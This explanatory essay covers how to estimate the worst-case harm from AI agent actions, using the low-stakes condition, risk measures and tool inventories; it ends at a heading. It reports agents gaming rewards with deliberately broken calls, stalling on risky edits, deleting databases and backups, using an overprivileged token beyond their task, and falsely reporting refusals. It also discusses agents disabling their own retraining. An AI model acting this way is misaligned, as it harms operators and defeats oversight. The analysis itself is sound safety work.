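# Estimating the maximum harm a bounded number of AI actions could cause

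## The low-stakes condition and the numbers it needs

A deployment of an AI system is low-stakes if no small number of the system's actions can cause unacceptable harm before people notice and correct it. The idea comes from theoretical research on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), which assumes it as a premise. To find out whether a real deployment is low-stakes, its operator needs to estimate how much damage one action can do, how damage adds up over several actions, and how many actions the system takes before someone stops it.

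If a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds and do nothing else, and its payment system rejects any refund above a fixed cap of $50, the agent's worst hundred actions could cost the shop $5,000. Calculating this doesn't require understanding or trusting the agent, as long as refunds really are all it can affect.

The harm from a coding agent's worst hundred actions is much harder to estimate. Such an agent is a language model that reads a company's source code, edits it, runs commands and puts the result into live service. One command could delete the customer database, or one edit could open a security hole that an attacker finds eight months later, while the other ninety-nine actions may hardly matter. No setting limits the total harm as the refund cap does, and a person may not review each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company is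 replacing the user's approval of each action in its coding agent with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic reports that in its tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. This suggests that fewer dangerous commands will get through, but it doesn't establish how much harm the worst of them could do.

### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined the low-stakes condition in April 2021. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, so only its average behaviour over long periods matters. These periods are much longer than the time it takes to gather new data and retrain the system.

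In the formal version, the system receives inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T], so T is the total number of decisions. Write U[t](y) for the expected utility (the value of how everything turns out, averaged over the possibilities) if people step in at time t to make the system output y, and the system is aligned at every step after that. Christiano then needs two numbers:

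- ρ (rho), the per-action damage bound, is a bound on the largest possible difference U[t](y) − U[t](y′) between two outputs the system might give.
- k, the latency, is the number of steps such that developers can train the system on everything up to time t before it has to make its decision at time t+k.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where O(…) means "at most some constant times".

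The size of ρ depends heavily on the clause about being aligned afterwards. If the refund agent pays the wrong customer, a well-behaved agent could write to the customer the next day and ask for the money back, so the loss is only what the shop fails to recover, plus some embarrassment. If the coding agent deletes the only copy of a database, later good behaviour can't restore it, so the whole loss counts against that one action. Irreversible harm, meaning damage that no later action can undo, will therefore often be what makes ρ large. Because ρ is a gap between two outputs, it also includes the harm of failing to act, as when a monitoring system gives no alarm during a fire.

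The product ρk bounds the damage a system can do before retraining takes effect. Suppose something changes in the inputs and the system starts choosing the worst available output every time. Developers can train on the first bad decision, but that training cannot affect the system's behavior until k decisions later. Each decision in the meantime does at most ρ damage, so k of them do at most ρk.

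The product ρk has to be small relative to the total value at stake. Otherwise the system could lose most of that value within one retraining cycle, and a long-run guarantee would not make up for the loss. For example, a large retailer could absorb a ρk of $50,000, but a loss of that size would put a corner shop out of business, even if both run the same agent with the same cap.

The √T makes the goal attractive over a long deployment, because the average permitted shortfall per decision is ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. But the total shortfall over T decisions can never exceed ρT anyway, so the goal improves on this ceiling only once √T is larger than k. If k is 1,000 and the hidden constant is one, that takes more than a million decisions. After a hundred million decisions, the permitted shortfall is a tenth of the ceiling. Until then, an operator is protected mostly by ρk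 being small.

### What changes if the condition holds

Christiano was interested in the condition because it removes a hard problem. A system that learned from past situations may behave badly in new ones, and developers cannot foresee all the new ones. If the stakes are low, they don't have to. When the inputs change, the system does badly until the developers train it on what happened and it adapts. Each episode does little harm, so good average behaviour plus continued correction is enough.

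Christiano acknowledged gaps in this argument. The √T bound is a theorem for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, when the loss function is convex (shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill always leads to the bottom), but the loss functions of neural networks are not convex. He expected a similar bound to hold anyway, partly on heuristic grounds and partly because the experiments he knew of seemed consistent with it. He also assumed a perfect training signal, though he conceded that nobody can compute the real U, since feedback on some decisions takes years to arrive.

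If the condition fails, a single unforeseen action can be fatal, so learning from mistakes is no longer safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. In their toy problem, "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner has no information that distinguishes them and can find out which is which only by trying one, when it is too late to change the outcome. No algorithm can guarantee a good result. In Christiano's terms, ρ is as large as everything at stake, so even k = 1 is too many.

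Some ways of scoring a learner hide this. Plaut and colleagues note that if the score depends only on how well the learner does from its current state, a learner in Hell counts as a success, because all its remaining actions are equally good. Christiano's U instead covers the whole future, so the step into Hell appears as one enormous difference at the moment of the choice.

A system that fails the low-stakes condition may still be safe to deploy, but the developer has to supply something different. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies learners that can consult a mentor, a supervisor who shows them what to do. It proves that in general an algorithm either consults the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The 2025 paper avoids this with further assumptions, mainly that knowledge carries over between similar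 situations, so the learner can ask for help only in unfamiliar ones, and less and less often. An operator can look at the system's mistakes afterwards when the stakes are low, but when they are high, someone has to step in before the action, at least whenever the situation is new.

So ρ is worth estimating separately from the error rate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that a system can have excellent average scores and still make a handful of extreme errors. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) says that even a very small failure rate produces many failures once people use a system millions of times. Whether those failures matter depends on how bad each can be.

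Data on real agents mostly bear on the rate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single operations such as running a command or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on the company's models. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call in isolation, so the study could not detect harm that builds up over a sequence. The share also doesn't measure the harm done by the worst call, which ρ depends on. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, but the share would have been the same if one of the 8,000 calls had wiped a hospital's records.

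### What Christiano assumed, and his warning

Christiano assumed the low-stakes condition to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of making sure that a system never fails disastrously on some rare input. He did not claim that real deployments meet the condition, and he gave no method for checking whether a given one does, since his purpose didn't require one. The lack of a method matters once people rely on the condition in practice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), for example, makes it one of the claims a developer would have to defend.

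In the discussion under his post, Christiano said he liked the assumption because it concerns the problem a system faces rather than the system itself. This is a useful guide for estimating ρ, because the bound should hold however badly the system behaves. The separation isn't perfect, and he acknowledged that U depends on the training procedure. His informal statement also requires that all AI systems be unable to quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from people.

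The requirement about training is easy to overlook in the formula. Suppose the coding agent can edit the software that retrains it. Disabling that software appears to do little harm when measured by ρ, because U assumes good behaviour from then on, and a well-behaved agent would report the fault and fix it. But k, which might have been a thousand, now has no limit. An estimate that treats k as a constant first has to rule out the agent disabling its own retraining.

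Christiano warned that even a deployment that meets the condition may not be safe. He described a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still cause huge trouble there if people cannot understand what the systems are doing. ρk would stay small throughout, because things would get worse one small piece at a time, but nobody would be able to judge any of the pieces. The product limits the damage done before developers *can* retrain the system, but it does not ensure that they will recognise the damage or train in the right direction.

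A mild version of this has already happened. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding agent Composer on live users' reactions, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes two ways this went wrong. The developers had been discarding examples where Composer made an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, it would have edited code far less often. Monitoring caught the change, and the developers rewrote the reward. No single response had done much harm, but the fast retraining had itself caused the problem for a time.

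### Actions and hours

The latency k is a count of actions, but operators usually know how often something happens, such as a review every morning or a new model version every quarter, rather than how many actions occur in between. To convert the delay into a count, they need an action rate. Then k = r × h, where r is the number of actions per hour across all running copies of the system and h is the delay in hours.

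*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect the data for the next training step. Between 25 and 33 million requests arrive in that time, so k is very large by Christiano's measure even though the loop takes only hours. The deployment may well still be low-stakes, because a person sees each suggestion and has to press a key to accept it, which should keep ρ tiny. According to the same post, most other developers release new models only every few months. Over 90 days, the same traffic would come to 36 billion requests.

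Agents that act on their own may take far fewer actions, but each action can do more. Fortune (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that attacked the AI company Hugging Face between July 9 and 13, 2026 took about 17,600 actions, or very roughly 150 to 180 an hour. At that rate, a person who checks in after 45 minutes is about 110 to 135 actions behind. (In Anthropic's data on its own coding agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work was about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% had grown to over 45 minutes.) Models acting at the same rate would take 750 to 900 actions during a five-hour retraining cycle and more than 300,000 during a 90-day one.

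What counts as one action is partly a choice, and Buhl and colleagues list it among their open questions. An operator could count single commands or whole tasks. If a task contains fifty commands, counting tasks makes k fifty times smaller and ρ up to fifty times larger, so the choice matters little if both numbers use the same unit. Measuring ρ per command but k in tasks could make a deployment look fifty times safer than it is.

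For estimating damage, the relevant delay h is the correction window, which is the time to detection plus the time needed to stop the system. Christiano's k starts from data that developers can already judge, but in practice judging takes time. Composer's users currently react within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect that with longer tasks they may return only every few hours or less often. A security hole may go unnoticed for months, and if the programmer accepted the code, the training signal will have recorded it as a success. But an operator who does notice a problem can often revoke a password or switch the system off without waiting for retraining.

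To find out whether a deployment is low-stakes, someone has to estimate:

- the most damage that one action can do (ρ), and how much of it is irreversible;
- how the damage from several actions adds up, and hence the bad-action threshold (Z), the smallest number of bad actions that can bring about an unacceptable outcome;
- the action rate, over all copies of the system;
- the time to detection, which runs from the first harmful action until someone able to respond knows of it;
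- the time from detection until the system stops doing harm and, timed separately, until people have repaired whatever they can;
- the total value at stake, and the loss that the operator would regard as unacceptable.

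## What "maximum" and "harm" mean in the estimate

Before estimating the most harm one action can do, an operator has to decide where to look for the worst case and what to compare it with. People use "maximum" in at least five ways, which can give figures that differ by a factor of hundreds for the same system.

### Five readings of "maximum"

Suppose a small travel company gives an AI agent an email account for dealing with hotels. The mail server delivers the agent's messages only to the company's 20 employees and the 60 hotels it books with. The agent can attach any file from a shared folder, where someone once saved a spreadsheet of 40,000 customers' passport numbers. The bookkeeper pays invoices that arrive by email, from a bank account that holds $250,000. The worst that one email can do depends on where the estimator looks:

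1. All logically possible outputs include any text sent to any address in the world. One such text is a working recipe for a dangerous virus, addressed to someone who would use it. The harm has no useful upper limit.
2. The agent's effective reach is everything it can in fact affect, including through other programs and through people who act on its messages. Strangers drop out, because the server won't deliver to them. The agent could still send the spreadsheet to a hotel clerk who sells it, or get the bookkeeper to pay out all $250,000. Its skill doesn't matter here, so the estimator has to allow for the most persuasive email anyone could write.
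3. If the estimator looks only at what the agent is capable of finding, skill does matter. Suppose tests show that the agent can forge a hotel invoice, but the bookkeeper phones the hotel about anything over $20,000 and the agent can't talk her out of it. The worst email then either leaks the spreadsheet, which takes no skill, or loses $20,000.
4. To find the worst scenario that people judge credible, the company's managers meet and list what they think could go wrong. The worst item on their list is a mistaken date that leaves a tour group without rooms, at a cost of $5,000. None of them remembers the spreadsheet.
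5. A high quantile of the loss distribution is the loss that, say, 99.9% of emails do not exceed. For this company it might be $500.

The low-stakes condition in Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* calls for the maximum within the system's effective reach. His definition of ρ covers any two outputs, but his U measures what each output would lead to in the actual deployment, where an email that the server refuses to deliver has no effect. An estimator has to consider everything logically possible only when they don't know what limits the effects of the system's outputs.

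An agent's effective reach can grow just when that would do the most harm. In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, US Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) compare effective reach to an undrawn credit line, which banking rules partly count as exposure. An attacker who takes over an agent will try permissions that the agent never uses in normal work. If the travel company's agent also has a forgotten permission to edit the server's delivery list, the limit of 80 recipients offers no protection.

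A figure based on capability is smaller, but it holds only for the model the company tested. A newer model might talk the bookkeeper out of phoning, and the company would then have to redo the estimate even though its mail server and bank account had not changed. A figure based on effective reach would still apply to the newer model.

A list of credible scenarios includes only what its writer can remember or imagine. Bank supervisors, who test banks against "severe but plausible" scenarios, have the same problem. One remedy is the reverse stress test, which starts from the failure and works backwards. The travel company's managers would ask which events could close the business, notice that losing $250,000 would, and then look for every way an email could cause a payment. That search would lead them to the bookkeeper even if they hadn't imagined an agent that forges invoices. Nagaraj and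 Lee think this method matters most for agents, because analysts generally can't list an agent's dangerous scenarios in advance.

### Quantiles and averages

The two most common quantile measures come from finance. Value-at-risk (VaR) at the 99% level is the loss that 99% of outcomes do not exceed. Expected shortfall (ES) at the 99% level is the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes. For a general level τ, it is the average of value-at-risk over all levels from τ to 1:

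ES(τ) = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from τ to 1.

Suppose the travel company knew the true cost of 10,000 typical emails. Of these, 9,800 cost nothing, 150 cost $20 each, 49 cost $500 each and one costs $250,000. The worst 1% consists of the $250,000 email, the 49 that cost $500 and 50 of those that cost $20. Together they cost $275,500, an average of $2,755 each. The last column of the table shows the same measures if the $250,000 email instead costs a hundred times as much.

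| Measure | Worst email costs $250,000 | Worst email costs $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $27.75 | $2,502.75 |
| 99% value-at-risk | $20 | $20 |
| 99% expected shortfall | $2,755 | $250,255 |
| Maximum | $250,000 | $25,000,000 |

Value-at-risk doesn't reflect the disaster, because it ignores the size of losses beyond the cut-off. Expected shortfall does, but it averages the disaster with 99 minor losses. It would still be $2,755 if each of the worst hundred emails cost that much. Similarly, the average would still be $27.75 if every email cost $27.75. The maximum can't be lower than the average, but it can be higher by any amount.

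Raising the level helps only partly. At 99.99%, expected shortfall equals the maximum because only one email is left in the tail, but value-at-risk is still $500. The company can calculate that expected shortfall only if it knows that the disastrous email exists, and its past records may not include such an email. A high percentage can also make the risk seem smaller than it is. If the agent sends 1,000 emails a day, the company should expect the $250,000 loss about once every ten days, even though 99.99% of emails cost $500 or less.

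Value-at-risk can also mislead an operator who approves agents one at a time. If an agent has a 0.6% chance of losing $250,000, its 99% value-at-risk is zero. If two such agents act independently, the chance that at least one loses the money is about 1.2%, so the pair's 99% value-at-risk is $250,000. The expected shortfall of a combination is never greater than the sum of the expected shortfalls of its parts, which is one reason Nagaraj and Lee build on it instead.

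Banks hold capital to cover the gap between their average loss and a high quantile of losses, set at 99.9% in the international rules for credit risk. Nagaraj and Lee apply this idea to AI agents. They budget for the average harm and size the safeguards to cover the gap between that average and a high quantile. They also explain that the quantile is less trustworthy for agents than for loans because attackers adapt to the defences, so the past year's attacks put no limit on the next year's.

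Christiano's ρ is partly an average too, because U is an expected value. If U is measured in dollars, an email with a one in 1,000 chance of costing $250,000 counts as a loss of only $250. U can correct for this if it gives the company's bankruptcy a much lower value than the lost money alone would suggest. An operator who estimates ρ in dollars should also record the worst outcome of each action.

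### The maximum credible accident

Nuclear regulators once chose their worst case by judgement. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed American reactors until 1975, had no reliable figures for how likely accidents were. So engineers and regulators chose a "maximum credible accident", the worst accident they thought plausible, and checked that the plant's design would protect the public from it. Mounfield, writing on the siting of nuclear plants, notes that the term was common until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and that its meaning varied with the type of reactor.

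In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study of what a major accident at a large nuclear plant could do. WASH-740 assumed that half the reactor core escaped into the air in the worst possible weather, from a plant with no containment building. It estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. When the AEC revised the study in 1964–65 for the larger reactors that engineers were then designing, the worst case rose to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion. Estimates of the likelihood of such an accident ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, so the AEC could hardly show that it was too improbable to matter.

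So the nuclear industry had two worst cases, one for licensing and a far larger one in WASH-740, and no agreed way to say how much weight the larger one deserved. In American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a history of the search for accident probabilities, WASH-740 appears as a burden on the AEC. Officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, but according to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* web page, engineers lacked the data and methods to prove it until the late 1960s. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the AEC's successor.)

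Probabilistic risk assessment came next. Analysts list the parts that can fail, trace how failures combine into an accident, and estimate the probability and consequences of each sequence. The first full example was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which drew such strong criticism that the NRC disavowed its executive summary. Then in 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. According to the American Nuclear Society history, the study had already identified key weaknesses behind that accident. Probabilistic assessment was used more widely afterward, and the NRC issued a policy statement on it in 1995. It has mostly supplemented the older approach rather than replacing it, since plants still have to withstand a fixed list of accidents.

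Those fixed accidents allow for only a single failure in the active safety systems, whereas Three Mile Island was a combination of ordinary failures. The travel company managers' list has the same weakness. A misfiled spreadsheet and a misaddressed email are each harmless, but an agent can cause harm by attaching the spreadsheet to the email. An operator can copy the practice of tracing combinations, but assigning probabilities to them is harder. Valves of the same kind fail at roughly steady rates that engineers can measure, whereas harmful actions by agents are rare, and Nagaraj and Lee describe the data on their frequency as thin and unstable.

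### Harm compared with what?

How much harm an action does depends on the alternative it is compared with. Christiano's ρ compares the worst available action with the best one. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares an action with what would otherwise have happened.

Richens and colleagues give an example in which Alice could give Bob her set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob is worse off by a set of clubs than he would be if Alice had taken the best action for him. But if Alice would normally keep her clubs, he is no worse off than he would have been anyway. They find it more intuitive to say that Alice failed to benefit Bob than that she harmed him.

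The difference can matter a lot for an agent. Suppose a hotel writes that a $30,000 group booking will lapse at 5 p.m. unless the travel company confirms it, and the agent doesn't reply. The best available action was to confirm, so by Christiano's measure the silence did $30,000 of harm. If the message would have sat unread until the next morning without the agent, the silence did no counterfactual harm. But if an employee would otherwise have read the message and confirmed in time, the counterfactual harm is also $30,000. Anyone who uses a counterfactual baseline therefore has to say what they assume would have happened without the agent.

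They also have to predict what other people would have done. In another of the paper's cases, an officer's action does zero harm because the soldier who dies would have died either way. By the same reasoning, an agent that leaks a passport number does almost no harm if a thief was going to steal it the next day. This may be the right answer when assigning blame, but an operator's safety bound shouldn't depend on what someone else would have done.

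For the low-stakes condition, the best available action is a more cautious baseline than doing nothing. If doing nothing is one of the agent's options, the expected loss compared with doing nothing cannot exceed ρ, so a bound on ρ also limits that loss. But ρ counts missed gains as harm. An agent that could have negotiated a $100,000 discount and didn't has a ρ of at least $100,000, although the company is no worse off than before. An operator who only wants to avoid becoming worse off can reasonably measure harm against doing nothing, unless doing nothing is itself dangerous, as it is for a fire alarm.

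### Whether harms share a unit

Most of the figures so far have been in dollars, but the worst email the travel agent could send might be the one that leaks 40,000 passport numbers or the one that loses $250,000. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no calculation can settle which is worse. A single session with an agent might leak credentials, misdirect money and break a rule, and they see "no defensible exchange rate" between a customer record, a dollar and a compliance breach. They think choosing a rate anyway just hides a value judgement inside a constant. They therefore represent harm as a list of separate quantities, which in their running example are financial loss in dollars, an index of data exposure and an index of compliance breaches.

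If they are right, there may be no single worst action. The leak exposes more records and the payment loses more money, so neither is the maximum. The estimator can still give a separate upper bound for each quantity, here 40,000 records and $250,000, though there may be no single email that reaches both.

A decision to deploy compares these harms anyway. If the travel company expects the agent to save it $60,000 a year and accepts some risk of a leak in return, it has treated that risk as costing less than $60,000. Not writing down a rate only makes this judgement harder for others to check. Nagaraj and Lee's framework leaves room for such judgements, because someone must specify which trade-offs between kinds of harm are permitted and which limits are absolute.

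The reply is correct, but one decision reveals very little about the exchange rate. It shows only that the company valued the risk at less than $60,000, which could mean $50 or $50,000. The low-stakes condition also doesn't require a full exchange rate. The company can set a limit for each kind of harm, such as $20,000 in losses and ten leaked records, and count the deployment as high-stakes if a few actions could exceed either limit. It needs an exchange rate only when it has to choose between safeguards, such as when it can afford to check attachments or invoices but not both.

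### Legal thresholds

Some laws set limits of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, contains the definition. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also have done one of the following:

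- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same figures, though older summaries give different ones. The version enacted in December 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The threshold in the amended text is more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than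 $1 billion, again in a single incident (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). A fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion.

Illinois has since passed a law with a virtually identical definition (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The numbers may outlast the state laws, because a draft federal bill repeats them and would stop states for three years from regulating how developers build AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). A Senate draft from September 2026 would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

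The word "or" in these definitions lets legislators avoid setting an exchange rate between lives and money. The $20 million per person that comes from dividing $1 billion by 50 people shouldn't be read as a price. An earlier draft of SB 53 used 100 people and the same $1 billion, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so the implied price would have doubled when legislators changed the number of people. The definitions also treat a death and a serious injury alike, so 51 serious injuries in one incident meet the threshold, but 50 deaths do not.

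The laws don't require developers to prove that a model can't cause this much harm. The word "foreseeable" also makes the definition closer to a list of credible scenarios than to the maximum within effective reach. The threshold applies to each incident, which can contain any number of actions. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved roughly 17,600 actions, would presumably count as one incident. A model that contributed to ten separate incidents with 40 deaths each would stay below the threshold every time.

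The statutory figures are far too high for most operators to use as their own limits. The travel company would go out of business after losing $250,000, far less than $1 billion. None of these laws sets a number for leaked passports.

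## The damage one action can do

Once an operator has set a limit for each kind of harm, they need to know whether a single action could exceed it. That depends on four things. Severity is how badly the action harms each record, account or person it touches, and reach is how many of them it touches directly. Spread is the further harm that follows when other systems or people act on the result. The recoverable share is the part of the direct damage that someone can undo. For one kind of harm, they fit together roughly like this:

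damage = severity × reach × (1 − recoverable share) + spread + cost of recovery

Imagine the travel company also lets its agent edit the booking database, which holds 3,000 bookings. Rebuilding a lost booking by phone costs $80, so a command that deletes all of them does $240,000 of direct damage. Restoring last night's backup recovers 95% of the bookings, which reduces that damage to $12,000, but takes $2,000 of a technician's time. Two tour groups also arrive at hotels that no longer have their bookings, which costs another $4,000. The total is $18,000, just under the company's limit of $20,000. Without a working backup, the total would be at least $244,000.

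Most of that difference comes from the recoverable share, which is easy to overestimate. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes two incidents from 2026 in which an agent destroyed backups along with the data. At DataTalks.Club, a coding agent deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. At PocketOS, an agent deleted a storage volume that held both the live database and backups of it. Both got their data back, but only because the hosting provider happened to have its own copies. An operator shouldn't count on such copies when setting a bound.

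### Going through the tools

To estimate ρ for a whole deployment, the operator can take the agent's tools one at a time and write down:

1. the widest arguments the tool accepts, going by what the software enforces and not by what the tool's description recommends;
2. the credential (password, key or token) behind the tool, and everything else that this credential opens;
3. the single call that would do the most damage, for each kind of harm;
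4. how that damage could spread, and how much of it someone could recover.

The largest entry for each kind of harm is then the estimate of ρ for that kind. A blog post for practitioners, tianpan.co's *The Pre-Launch Blast Radius Inventory* (2026), recommends a similar list. It also warns that the team that built the agent rarely knows the answers, because they lie in the systems that the agent calls. For the travel company, the list might look like this:

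| Tool | Widest arguments | Credential | Worst single call | What the company could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Any text, any file in the shared folder, any of 80 recipients | The company mailbox | Leaks 40,000 passport numbers, or gets the bookkeeper to pay out $250,000 | None of the leak, perhaps part of the payment |
| Edit bookings | Any database command | An account that can also delete tables | Deletes all 3,000 bookings | 95%, if the backup works |
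| Read folder | Any file | A storage account that can also delete files | Little harm by itself | Not applicable |

The folder tool supplies the spreadsheet for the leak even though it looks harmless, so combinations like this need their own analysis. Its credential also allows more than the tool does, which matters if the agent can get the credential itself. The PocketOS agent got its access this way when it had a login problem during a task on test data and found a token in an unrelated file. The token had far more authority than the task required.

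A tool can accept broader arguments than its description suggests. Kaya and colleagues gave their test agents a tool for running one database statement at a time, but the underlying software accepted several statements in one call, so the worst single call was a whole script. A command can also have a wide effect with no arguments. Valkey, one of the databases they tested, keeps data in numbered sections, and every connection starts in section 0, where the researchers had put the live data. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials that lost data, the loss occurred because an agent trying to empty the test data emptied section 0 instead. An inventory that described this command as "clears the test data" would have badly understated the damage it could do.

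An operator can test the recoverable share instead of guessing it. In a part of their study that used no AI, Kaya and colleagues wrote scripts for 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting every row, ran them against four database engines, and then tried to restore the data. This method suits ρ well because the result doesn't depend on how likely any particular model is to make the mistake. With the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, the researchers recovered every lost row that they had marked as protected.

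On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the backup did not remove a new superuser (an account with every permission) that the script had created, because the backup covered the shop's data but not the tables where these engines keep their accounts. A restore can therefore recover all of the data and still leave the most dangerous change in place. The 22 mistakes come largely from real incidents, so they are credible, but they may not include the worst possible call. The researchers also restored the data within about ten minutes, whereas a real company might notice the loss weeks later.

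### Scores for damage

Spread is harder to put in a table, and several researchers have tried to compute it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) covers agents that repair failing web services. It starts from a map of which services depend on which, and scores an action a like this:

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s|a)

The sum covers every service s within three steps of the one the agent changes. The weight w(s) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s|a) is the fraction of a simulated period during which the service works badly. It counts as working badly if its 99th-percentile response time rises by more than 50% or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

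The score lets an operator quickly see that restarting one service will disturb six others. But the weights measure traffic, so a payroll service with ten requests a day adds almost nothing to the score, even if its failure leaves a thousand people unpaid. The three-step limit comes from a pilot study in which effects further away made up less than 2% of total degradation. That figure is a total over many actions, so a rare action could still do most of its damage four steps away.

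DamageFlow, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, scores damage more broadly. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, the paper that introduces it, argues that agent tests usually record only whether an attack succeeded, although the result may be a wrongly worded draft or a deleted code repository. DamageFlow puts agents in sealed-off copies of an email system, a document collection, a code repository and a registry of tools. The attacks include instructions hidden in text the agent reads, tampered tools, and malicious instructions passed from one agent to another.

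The scoring software compares the system's state before and after the agent acts, and ignores the agent's own account of what it did, which can be false. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, found that one family of models made a forbidden change while saying it had refused. A grader reading only the transcript would have marked that as safe.

DamageFlow's Blast Radius Score has four parts: how sensitive the resource is, how strongly the action affects it, how far the effect spreads, and what recovery costs. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, attacks succeeded 20% of the time against each of two agents, but one agent's score was 89 times the other's. If each agent faced each scenario once, each failed 16 times, but one did far more damage when it failed.

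The figure of 89 depends on weights that someone chose. The travel company would also have to choose weights if it scored its two worst emails. If it counts each leaked passport number as $5, the leak scores $200,000 and the fraudulent payment is worse. At $10 each, the leak scores $400,000 and becomes the worse of the two. The ranking holds for any sensible weights only when one outcome is at least as bad as the other on every part of the score. Khurdi avoids some of these choices by pricing damage in dollars wherever the affected database has a column for money, but that was possible in only five of 20 test tasks.

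Even so, a score like this is good evidence that the attack-success rate leaves out something important. It can also be useful for deciding where to put safeguards. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, propose dividing the trust in an agent's current state by an action's "risk load" and using the ratio to decide whether to allow the action, ask the user or block it. A rough ordering of actions is often enough for this purpose.

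A bound on ρ needs more than an ordering, because a low score can't be converted into the number of dollars or records an agent could lose. DamageFlow measures the damage that occurred in its scenarios, while ρ depends on the worst call available. Mathematical proof doesn't remove the dependence on weights either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that when one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's blast radius is never larger than the first's. The deployer's infrastructure assigns each resource a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much that resource counts towards the blast radius. If someone gives the customer database a weight of 0.1 when it should be 0.9, the theorem still holds, but an agent with a small budget can destroy the database.

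### Why shares of calls don't bound ρ

Irreversible actions seem to be rare, at 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Of those calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. These figures are fairly reassuring about typical use. Anthropic expects true human involvement to be lower, because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

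Like the 0.8%, the other two shares don't limit the harm from the worst call. That call could be one of the roughly 200,000 from agents without a visible safeguard, or one that Claude labelled wrongly. If 0.1% of the calls that Claude considered reversible were not, there would be about 990 more irreversible calls. These errors probably wouldn't be random, because Claude judged each call by itself and so was most likely to miss calls that look routine and do their harm later. For example, copying a file is reversible unless the destination is a public website.

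The study also rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10, grouped similar calls and reported the average for each group. The highest average it lists is 6.0, for calls that plant backdoors to steal access keys, but a group with that average can include calls rated 10. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups were security tests. To protect privacy, the study left out groups with too few calls or customers, so an unusual and very harmful kind of call might not appear at all. In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize safety tests that run an agent a few times and report one safety rate. They propose searching through the agent's possible sequences of actions instead.

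The 0.8% figure is more useful for planning safeguards. If it also held for a company whose agent makes 1,000 calls a day, a person would have to approve only about eight of them to check every irreversible action. The company would still need a reliable way to recognise those eight.

### Measuring irreversibility

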